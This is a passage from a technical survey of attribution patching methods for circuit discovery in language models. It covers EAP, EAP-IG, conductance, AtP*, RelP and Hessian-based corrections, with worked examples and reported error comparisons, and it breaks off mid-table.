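People were estimating a component's importance from a first-order expansion before the method was used in circuit research. Kramár and colleagues cite Figurnov and others (2016) and Molchanov and others (2017). In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig used a similar gradient score to decide which attention heads they could remove from a model. Conmy and colleagues adapted this score as a baseline to compare with ACDC, replacing zeros with corrupted activations. They noted that the result equals attribution patching for nodes, apart from an absolute value.

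Nanda, who introduced attribution patching under that name, takes the gradient at the corrupted run:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

This estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation rather than corrupting one. If the metric were linear, the two scores would differ only in sign, but in a real network they can rank components differently.

Nanda also described the edge form and tried it on IOI in GPT-2 small. The scores between pairs of heads were sparse, and the highest-scoring edges included some of the main ones in the known circuit. One head that detects repetition had no high-scoring incoming edges, because the earlier head it depends on behaves the same on both prompts.

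Hanna and colleagues credit Nanda with EAP. Syed, Rager and Conmy made its use systematic in 2023 by scoring every edge of the graph, turning the ranking into a circuit-finding algorithm, and comparing that algorithm with ACDC. They took the gradient at the clean run, as most later work on edges does.

### The first comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and must name the next argument. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and Syed and colleagues treated these circuits as the right answers.

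They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve. The curve plots the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method recovers against the share of other edges it wrongly includes, as it lowers its threshold to admit more edges. An area of 1 means that every circuit edge ranks above every edge outside the circuit, and random ordering would give 0.5.

EAP had the largest area on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did better on Docstring. Averaged over the three tasks, EAP had the largest area, and it used a tiny fraction of the compute.

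Scoring edges instead of nodes may explain part of the improvement. A node score cannot distinguish between the edges that leave a node, so it includes many that do not matter. In the earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, the node-based gradient score did worse than ACDC on all three tasks, even when each method used the better of two metrics. The areas were 0.84 against 0.87 on IOI, 0.71 against 0.85 on Greater-Than and 0.82 against 0.98 on Docstring.

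On IOI, the scores of edges in the hand-found circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The signs also matched the heads' known roles. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from the heads that write against the right name had mostly positive scores. Ranking by signed score would put these two groups at opposite ends, which is a reason to rank by absolute value instead.

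### Poor estimates and good rankings

The result was puzzling because EAP approximates the activation patching that ACDC performs. A nearly perfect approximation might be expected to do about as well as exact patching. Syed and colleagues tested the approximation on Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, and found that EAP's scores were only weakly related to the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

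The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the scores seem to be noisy, with some severe overestimates, rather than uniformly twice too large. The slope of such a line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is 0.52, the square root of 0.27, so the exact effects and the scores must have almost the same spread. The worst cases Syed and colleagues examined were all edges from the embedding. For one of them, the score predicted a large rise in the logit difference where exact patching produced only a slight one.

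EAP can tolerate such errors because it uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged, and even uneven errors do no harm if the important edges stay above the cut-off. Take four edges with exact effects of 2, 1, 0.02 and 0.01, and scores of 0.8, 3, 0.05 and 0.03. The $R^2$ is only about 0.17, but the two edges with the largest effects still get the two highest scores. Most edges in real graphs also have effects close to zero, so the main task is to separate a few large effects from thousands of tiny ones.

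Later work supports the distinction between accuracy and ranking. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact effects on all six tasks, but plain EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG generally ranked edges better only among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit.

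The top of a ranking is also easy to check. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. They then made a few hundred exact measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest scores, and found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

A poor estimate can also help by highlighting heads that exact patching can make look unimportant, such as the backup name movers in IOI. Nanda observes that a linear estimate is likely to give these heads a large score, because their response is strongly non-linear between the two ends of the patch. That score would be wrong as a prediction of the exact effect, but the heads belong to the circuit, so the error would raise agreement with a hand-found circuit. The ROC comparison therefore cannot distinguish this kind of error from accurate estimation.

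### Hand-found circuits as a standard

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the hand-found circuits used as the right answer. Conmy and colleagues had already warned that these were unreliable, because they probably included superfluous edges and missed more important ones. The IOI circuit in their tests has 1,041 edges, about 3 per cent of the graph. If EAP correctly ranks a superfluous edge low, its measured performance falls. If it finds an edge that the original researchers overlooked, that edge counts as a false positive.

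Judging methods by whether they recover a known circuit also favours methods that resemble the one used to find it. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by patching, so a method that estimates patching effects should recover many of the same components, including any that patching wrongly picks out. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that this test cannot measure success on a task whose circuit is still unknown.

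The area under the curve also treats all edges as equally important, so ranking one of the 1,041 edges last lowers it by less than 0.001, even if the circuit cannot work without that edge. Hanna and colleagues found such an edge in subject-verb agreement, between the embedding and the first MLP. EAP did not give it a high score, and its circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they contained about 1,000 edges.

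Later tests of how well the selected edges perform the task favoured ACDC instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent. The paper attributes this to ranking edges independently, which can select a disconnected set with no working route from input to output. Although the paper used larger models and a different variant of EAP from the 2023 experiment, its results show that a high rate of recovery does not guarantee that the circuit works as a whole.

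Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges recovered the Docstring circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended this combination for future work. If EAP reduces GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, ACDC needs at most 1,000 tests per input pair instead of 32,491. EAP should err on the side of keeping edges, because ACDC can remove an edge that EAP wrongly kept but cannot restore one that EAP wrongly discarded.

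## When the linear estimate is wrong, and how it is corrected

The attribution score uses the slope of the metric at the clean activation to predict the effect of a change in the activation that may be large. The prediction fails if the slope changes along the way. In the simplest case, saturation, the activation is already so high that the metric no longer responds to small changes in it.

Let $M(a) = \min(a, 1)$, with a clean activation of 2 and a corrupted activation of 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. The function is flat at $a = 2$, so the attribution score is $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$. With the gradient from the corrupted run, where the slope is 1, the score is −2, which overstates the size of the effect.

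Averaging the slope over the path between 0 and 2 corrects the estimate. The slope is 1 on the lower half and 0 on the upper half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, which is exact. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, averaging over the whole path is exact for any smooth function of one activation. In practice, researchers average over a few points. With five points, at $a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6$ and $2$, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8.

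### Averaging the gradient between two inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this averaging in 2017, under the name integrated gradients, to find which parts of an input matter to a prediction. Hanna and colleagues applied it to edges in EAP-IG. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} M\!\left(t' + \tfrac{k}{m}(t - t')\right)$$

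where $t$ and $t'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted input, and $m$ is the number of steps. The difference in $u$'s output is the same as in plain EAP. Only the gradient changes: it is now an average over blends of the two inputs. With $m = 1$ the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP.

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 integration steps on three tasks. Two steps gave poor circuits for Greater-Than, but all larger numbers worked about equally well, and the team chose five. Image researchers usually need 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuit search needs fewer steps because it may not require an accurate integral, and because a matched pair of sentences probably produces more similar activations than a photograph and a black image do.

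Five steps take five backward and six forward passes per pair, including the corrupted run. This takes about as much compute as 16 forward passes, against four for EAP. A variant that averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs needs less compute, and EAP-IG outperformed it on just one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. In the saturation example, this variant gives the exact effect, −1, but only because the bend lies halfway along the path. If the metric levelled off at 0.5 instead of 1, the exact effect would be −0.5, but the variant would still give −1.

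### Interpolating inputs or activations

EAP-IG blends the inputs, so every activation in the network changes at once, whereas the calculation for $\min(a, 1)$ changed one activation and held everything else fixed. Adding steps brings the single-activation method closer to the exact patching effect, but does not do the same for EAP-IG.

The AND and OR circuits show how the linear estimate can be wrong. Suppose $A$ and $B$ rise together from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean.

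| | Derivative with respect to $A$ | Average over the path | EAP-IG score of $A$, many steps | Exact effect of corrupting $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | $B$ | ½ | −½ | −1 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $1 - B$ | ½ | −½ | 0 |

EAP-IG splits the credit evenly in both cases. Both scores misestimate the effect of patching, but the error in the second case can help a circuit search because it gives credit to a component that has a backup. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found more faithful circuits with EAP-IG even though its estimation error was not consistently lower than EAP's.

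Interpolating one activation at a time is accurate but slow, because each component needs its own series of runs. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. The interpolation is therefore slower than the exact patching it approximates, and it is useful mainly as a reference for comparing gradient methods.

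Marks and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024. They interpolate the outputs of one block at a time, where a block is all the components that the model computes in parallel, such as the heads of one layer. The number of passes therefore grows with the depth of the model. GPT-2 small has 24 such blocks, not counting the embedding, so five steps take at least 120 forward passes instead of five. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant and their own produced circuits of about the same quality.

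### Conductance: weighting each gradient by the distance moved

Another drawback of interpolating inputs is that EAP-IG weights every gradient on the path equally, even though an activation does not change evenly with the input. It may barely change for most of the path and then jump. The gradients during the jump should then count for more, because most of the activation's change happens there.

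Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct the weights with a method called CEAP. It scores edges by conductance, a quantity from earlier work on attribution:

$$C(a) = \int \nabla_a M \cdot da \;\approx\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k) \cdot \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Here $x^0$ is the corrupted input, $x^K$ is the clean one, and $a^k$ is the activation at the $k$-th blend. Integrated gradients replace each step $a^{k+1} - a^k$ with the average step $(a^K - a^0)/K$. Because the path runs from corrupted to clean, the signs are the opposite of those in the attribution scores above, but this does not affect a ranking by absolute value.

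CEAP needs the same number of passes as EAP-IG for a given number of steps, but it must compute the dot products for all edges at every step. EAP-IG can average the gradients first and compute the dot products once.

Wu and colleagues justify conductance with a property they call additive order preservation. Take a function that is a sum of separate branches,

$$F(x) = \sum_b f_b\big(y_b(x)\big)$$

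Patching branch $b$ changes $F$ only by the change in $f_b$. A score has the property if it ranks the branches by absolute value in the same order as these changes do. According to the paper's theorem, conductance has the property but integrated gradients do not.

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $y_b$ involves only $f_b$, so conductance integrates the slope of $f_b$ along the path that $y_b$ takes. The integral of a gradient along a path depends only on the end points, so conductance equals the change in $f_b$. In this additive setting, conductance therefore gives the sizes of the patching effects as well as their order.

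In a counterexample for integrated gradients, $x$ moves from 0 to 3. The first branch's activation $y_1$ rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over the three unit intervals. The output's slope with respect to $y_1$ is 1 in the first and last intervals and 0 in the middle one. The second branch is linear and contributes 1/3 per interval.

| | Change in the activation | Average slope | Integrated gradients | Conductance | Exact change in the output |
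|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Branch 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients rank the first branch higher, although patching the second has the larger effect. Most of the change in $y_1$ happens where the output does not depend on it, and averaging the gradients with equal weights does not account for this. Wu and colleagues give the integrated-gradient values as 10/3 and 3, omitting a factor of 1/3 that does not affect the order.

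The theorem covers sums of separate branches. The residual stream is a sum, but later layers combine its terms non-linearly, so the guarantee does not extend to them. For the AND and OR circuits, conductance gives each input ½, just as integrated gradients do. The main measured benefit of CEAP is that its circuits vary less when researchers resample the input pairs.

### Repairs for attention and cancellation

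Other methods correct one known cause of error. AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects two: saturated attention and cancellation.

A head turns its attention scores into weights with a softmax, which is almost flat once one position dominates. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score of "keys" exceeds the other by 6. The weight on "keys" is then 0.9975, and its slope is only 0.0025. If corrupting the query changes the difference from 6 to −6, the linear estimate is that the weight falls by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995 because almost all the attention moves to the other position. AtP\* avoids this error by computing the new attention weights exactly from the corrupted query or key. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them, so it uses a linear estimate only for what happens after the softmax.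 This step needs no additional backward pass.

Cancellation occurs when a node affects the metric through two routes with opposite signs. Suppose corrupting a node lowers the metric by 1.0 along a direct route to the logits and raises it by 0.8 through a later MLP, for a total effect of −0.2. If the linear estimate is correct for the first route but gives 1.0 for the second, a 25% error, the node's score is zero.

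The second part of AtP\*, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and then averages the absolute values of the scores. When it blocks the layer with the MLP, the direct route remains and the node scores 1.0. Averaging over the 11 layers of GPT-2 small other than the node's own gives 0.09 instead of zero. GradDrop takes 12 backward passes instead of one in this model, and its scores no longer show whether a node supports or opposes the answer. Scoring edges separately, as EAP does, is a partial alternative.

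GIM, by Edin and colleagues, also changes the treatment of the softmax, but for a different reason. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when one falls, the others rise. If a head attends to two positions that carry the same information, lowering one weight shifts attention to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. Each position then looks unimportant. Exact patching of either attention score also has little effect, so the linear estimate is not the cause. GIM alters the backward pass so that this compensation no longer hides each position's contribution.

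This deliberately moves the scores away from single-component patching effects, and Zhang and Wang's results are consistent with that aim. They compared several methods by top-5 relative error, which is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.07 to 54.71 per cent. In a separate comparison over the attention heads of Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, and a reimplementation of AtP\* reduced it to 2.9. GIM's effect on the error thus depends on whether one averages over many heads or looks only at the most important ones.

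EAP-GP, which Lin Zhang and others proposed in 2025, averages gradients along a path between two inputs, as EAP-IG does, but changes the path. A straight line can run through long saturated regions, where the metric is flat and the gradients add little. EAP-GP uses the gradients to choose each next point so that the path avoids these regions. Like EAP-IG, it moves all components together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one component.

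### Relevance coefficients instead of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the three passes of attribution patching but change the rules of the backward pass. They replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. The score of a node becomes

$$s_{\text{RelP}}(u) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \rho_u$$

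For linear layers, $\rho$ follows the ordinary gradient rule. At non-linear operations, RelP treats part of the operation as a constant. For example, the activation function GELU computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, which makes the slope $\Phi(x)$ and ignores how $\Phi$ changes with $x$. Where a model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the relevance to avoid counting it twice.

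Holding $\Phi(x)$ fixed gives the output divided by the input, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. In the saturation example, this slope is ½ at $a = 2$, and the estimate of −1 is exact because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1, patching would have no effect, but the estimate would be −0.5.

The rule for layer normalisation has a clearer justification. Apart from subtracting the mean, layer normalisation divides a vector by its length. Suppose the clean vector is $(1, 0)$ and the corrupted one is $(0, 1)$. The normalised vector changes by $(-1, 1)$. The gradient at the clean vector predicts a change of $(0, 1)$, because dividing by the length cancels any small change along the vector's own direction. RelP treats the length as a constant and correctly predicts $(-1, 1)$. The rule is exact whenever the clean and corrupted vectors have the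 same length, and the lengths are probably often similar in matched pairs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 IOI pairs and measured the correlation of each method's scores with exact patching effects.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
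| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP. RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, which attribution patching already estimated well. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, had the weakest results.

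A single large outlier can reduce a correlation to zero, so the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large does not mean that attribution patching was wrong about every MLP. The first MLP is known to be problematic in the GPT-2 models. A correlation can also be high when the scores are all too large or too small by the same factor.

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching, but it needs a suitable set of rules for each architecture. In these tests, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the available rule for attention weights, so the ordinary gradient still passed through the softmax.

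### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang start from the error itself instead of from a particular cause. The exact effect minus the attribution score consists of the terms that attribution patching drops from the Taylor expansion:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3$$

Here $\delta$ and $H$ are the step and the matrix of second derivatives from that expansion, and $\Phi$ is everything beyond the quadratic term. The constant $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path.

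$H$ describes the whole network downstream of the component, and the curvature of the component itself, such as the second derivative of a neuron's activation function, is a poor substitute. When Zhang and Wang made this substitution, the errors exceeded 750 per cent, worse than with no correction at all. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Zhang and Wang conclude that local repairs such as AtP\* and GIM leave out the main source of error.

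RelP's rules are also local, but its results do not contradict this. RelP applies the rules to every operation that the backward pass crosses, so they also change the estimate of the downstream response. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity, so the two approaches still have not been compared directly.

Dividing the quadratic term by the attribution score $\hat\Delta$ gives a reliability score:

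$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

If $\tilde R$ is 0.1, the largest omitted term is a tenth of the estimate. If $\tilde R$ is near 1, that term could cancel the estimate or double it. When the higher-order remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the ratio of the true error to the score.

As a warning signal, $\tilde R$ catches most large errors but gives many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose error exceeded 50 per cent. However, it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had such an error. $\tilde R$ was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest shifts or the smallest effects.

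### Correcting with Hessian-vector products

The correction adds the quadratic term to the attribution score:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

$H$ is too large to write out for a vector with thousands of coordinates, but the formula uses only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass computes the gradient $g$ and records how it depends on the activation. A second pass differentiates the single number $g \cdot \delta$ to give the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, whose dot product with $\delta$ is the required term. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this procedure took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

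A quadratic fitted at one end of a long path can overshoot. For example, if $M(a) = a^5$ and the activation changes from 1 (clean) to 0 (corrupted), the exact effect is −1. The linear estimate is −5, and adding the quadratic term of 10 changes it to +5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error.

The multi-step form divides the path into $K$ equal parts and applies the correction afresh at the start of each:

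$$\hat\Delta_{\text{MS}} = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left( s \cdot g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top H_j\, s \right)$$

Each part is a step $s = \delta/K$, and $g_j$ and $H_j$ are the gradient and the second derivatives at the activation $a_{\text{clean}} + js$. With five steps, the estimate for the function $a^5$ is −0.85. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/K^2$, so it is 25 times smaller with five steps than with one.

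Neither version of the formula fully corrects for saturation. For $\min(a, 1)$, the slope and curvature are both zero at the clean activation, so a single correction leaves the score at 0. The procedure treats $\tilde R$ as infinite when the attribution score is exactly zero, so it would flag the component but not correct its score. Five steps reach the part of the path where the slope is 1 and give a score of −0.8, the same as averaging the gradient.

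The following table gives the top-5 relative errors, in per cent, for some of the 14 combinations that Zhang and Wang tested.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Isolated interpolation, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
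| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | Not run |

On IOI, the method works very well in two of these three models. In the third, Pythia-410M, the shift is too large for a single quadratic to approximate well, and one correction more than doubles the error. Five corrections bring the error only modestly below that of plain attribution patching.

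Estimates for factual recall remain poor throughout. Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts for that task and for Greater-Than by inserting a random token at one position, so these pairs do not isolate a task feature as a matched pair does. They also tried prompts that swap one landmark for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On those prompts, one correction reduced the average error by 54 per cent in GPT-2 small and 59 per cent in Pythia-410M.

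In theory, isolated interpolation approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26 per cent with ten steps and 18.47 per cent with 35. Some of that error must come from something other than coarse steps, and finer steps are unlikely to remove it.

Correcting the linear estimate can substantially change a head's rank, as it does for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11). Zhang and Wang describe this head as a detector of repeated tokens, although Wang and colleagues had classed it among the heads that attend to the previous token. Exact patching on IOI gives it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would omit it. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the head, and one correction raises its estimate to 0.404 and its rank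 to 12th. Attribution patching alone finds 19 of the top 20 heads under exact patching, and with the correction it finds all 20.

The error also depends on the type of component. For MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent when Zhang and Wang patched the input to the activation function and 4.3 per cent when they patched its output. Patching the output skips one non-linear step. The correction reduced the error for inputs by two thirds and barely changed the error for outputs, so anyone who can score the outputs has little need for it.

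### What the correction costs

For each head and prompt, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for one correction and ten for five corrections. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head and prompt, so it needs less compute than even one correction if one computes the corrections head by head.

The method saves compute only if many components share a calculation. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, in which one Hessian-vector product covers all components and each takes its own coordinates from the result. Component $i$ then receives

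$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The correction needs only the term with $j = i$. The other terms measure how component $i$ interacts with other components when they all move together, which does not happen when only one is patched. Zhang and colleagues later treated these cross terms as noise and gave each component's shift a random sign, so that the cross terms cancel on average over repeated products. The multi-step form makes it harder to share computation across components, because it needs gradients at points where only one component has moved.

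One can also correct only the components whose $\tilde R$ exceeds a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement for 28 per cent of the compute. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 selected 7 to 19 per cent of the components and lowered the median error by only 10 to 30 per cent.

### Learning the errors from exact measurements

If exactly patching one component takes little compute, a researcher with a fixed amount of compute can patch the components with the largest scores and keep the linear estimates for the rest. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which makes better use of the same compute. It uses each exact measurement both to replace that component's linear estimate and to calculate the estimate's error, which may also affect components that haven't been measured.

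On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP exploits this as follows:

1. Compute attribution scores for all components.
2. Sort the components by the size of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a small random sample from each.
3. Patch the sampled components exactly and take the median of their errors.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patching of the components with the largest scores.
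5. Add the median error to the score of every component not yet measured.

The sample must be representative, because components with large scores have atypical errors. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from the components with the largest scores instead, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

The sample also uses up measurements that could have verified more large scores. Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as an identity. The total reduction in error, compared with spending everything on verification, is

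$$H_U - E_U - C$$

where $H_U$ is the benefit of the best possible common shift for the unmeasured components, $E_U$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a small sample, and $C$ is the error that the displaced verifications would have removed.

With 256 measurements per layer of MLP neurons, Guided-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 per cent on IOI, 26 per cent on factual recall and 20 per cent on subject-verb agreement. The baseline was verification that ran for the same total time, so the comparison accounts for the time spent on the sample. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, Guided-AP also had a lower error than the Hessian-vector corrections and isolated interpolation at the settings tested.

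The saving in time depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, verification alone needed 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the total error below 1 per cent of the total effect, while Guided-AP needed 2.1 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, 32 verifications reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, and Guided-AP took three times as long. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2 per cent.

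These gains come mostly from the thousands of neurons with small effects. Verification alone already finds nearly all the neurons with the largest effects, so the shift helps little if a researcher only wants those.

A second version of Guided-AP uses errors measured on some prompts to correct scores on others. When attribution patching overestimates a component on one prompt, it often does so on other prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of attention heads on a set of calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its average score on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent. The calibration had measured heads mainly on prompts where their scores were large, and their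 errors there were probably not typical.

Zhang and colleagues project that, where this correction helps, it saves as much compute as calibration used after 500 to 2,700 prompts. They also used past errors to choose which heads to verify on each new prompt, and they project that this method would need 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to do the same. Hanna and colleagues used at most 2,000 input pairs per task, so many circuit studies would be too small to benefit.

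### Matching the repair to the failure

| Cause of the error | Suitable repair | Passes needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric is flat at the clean input | EAP-IG, CEAP or EAP-GP | Several forward and backward passes per pair | All components move together |
| One position dominates a head's attention | Exact attention weights, as in AtP\* | No extra backward pass | Applies only to queries and keys |
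| Two routes nearly cancel | GradDrop, or edge scores | One backward pass per layer for GradDrop | GradDrop loses the sign |
| Normalisation and activation functions | RelP | Same as attribution patching | Rules depend on the architecture |
| Moderate curvature downstream | One Hessian-vector correction | One extra backward pass if components share it | Overshoots when the shift is long |
| Many components err in the same direction | Guided-AP | A few hundred exact patches per layer | Hardly changes the top of the ranking |

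Researchers seldom know in advance what will make the estimate wrong. For a model of moderate size, a sensible check is to patch the few dozen highest-scoring components exactly and compare the results with their scores. If the two agree, no correction is necessary. This check cannot find a component like L4H11, whose score is far too low, so some lower-scoring components should also be patched, as in the sampling step of Guided-AP.

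More accurate scores do not always lead to a better circuit. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, five Hessian-vector corrections reduced the top-5 error for attention heads from 16.53 to 6.58 per cent. But when Zhang and Wang built circuits from edge scores for the same model and task, the corrections made the circuits worse. Their measure of how far circuits of different sizes depart from the model's behaviour rose from 0.0445 with plain EAP to 0.0509 with one correction and 0.0544 with five. In the other five settings they tested, the multi-step correction gave better circuits than both EAP and EAP-IG.

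This is partly because selection uses only the order of the scores, so correcting thousands of small scores can halve the average error without changing which edges are in the circuit.

Component scores and circuit tests also rely on different experiments, since a circuit has to work with corrupted values nearly everywhere around it. Wu and colleagues give a similar reason why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, despite the theorem in CEAP's favour. Conductance follows the activations as the whole input moves from corrupted to clean, but the activations inside the circuit take a different path once the excluded edges are fixed at their corrupted values. Even exact patching scores would be misleading in an OR circuit, because each input has an effect of zero when patched alone, and a search that discards both loses the behaviour.

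## Combining scores over many input pairs

EAP takes the mean of each edge's scores over all input pairs before it selects a circuit, so anything that shifts the means can change which edges the circuit contains.

### What the mean estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a problem of inferring a population from a sample. The population is every input pair of a given kind, and the target is an edge's average patching effect over that population, $\mu_e$. With $n$ pairs, the mean attribution score is

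$$\bar s_e = \mu_e + b_e + \varepsilon_e$$

where $b_e$ is the average error of the linear estimate and $\varepsilon_e$ is the sampling error. If an edge's scores have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the sampling error has standard deviation $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$.

Using more pairs reduces the sampling error but not the error of the linear estimate, because the latter tends to have the same sign across prompts. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the linear estimate's error.

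Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary between inputs by patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which they describe as a low signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is low for a single pair, but the average over many pairs is much steadier. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the sampling error over 1,000 pairs is only about 3 per cent of the mean. Circuits can still change from sample to sample because selection uses a sharp cut-off and many edges have means close to it.

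The mean also hides how an effect is distributed. An edge that lowers the metric by 0.5 on one pair in a hundred, and does nothing on the rest, has a mean effect of −0.005. For example, the circuits in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) lacked many early sparse features that the task should require, mostly detectors for words that occurred in only one example.

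### Cancelling signs and alternatives to the mean

Suppose an edge scores +0.8 on half the pairs and −0.8 on the other half. Its mean score is zero, although it matters on every pair. The table compares it with two other hypothetical edges. The last column gives the share of pairs on which each edge has one of the two largest absolute scores.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Mean of absolute values | In the top two |
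|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.8 on half the pairs, −0.8 on half | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |
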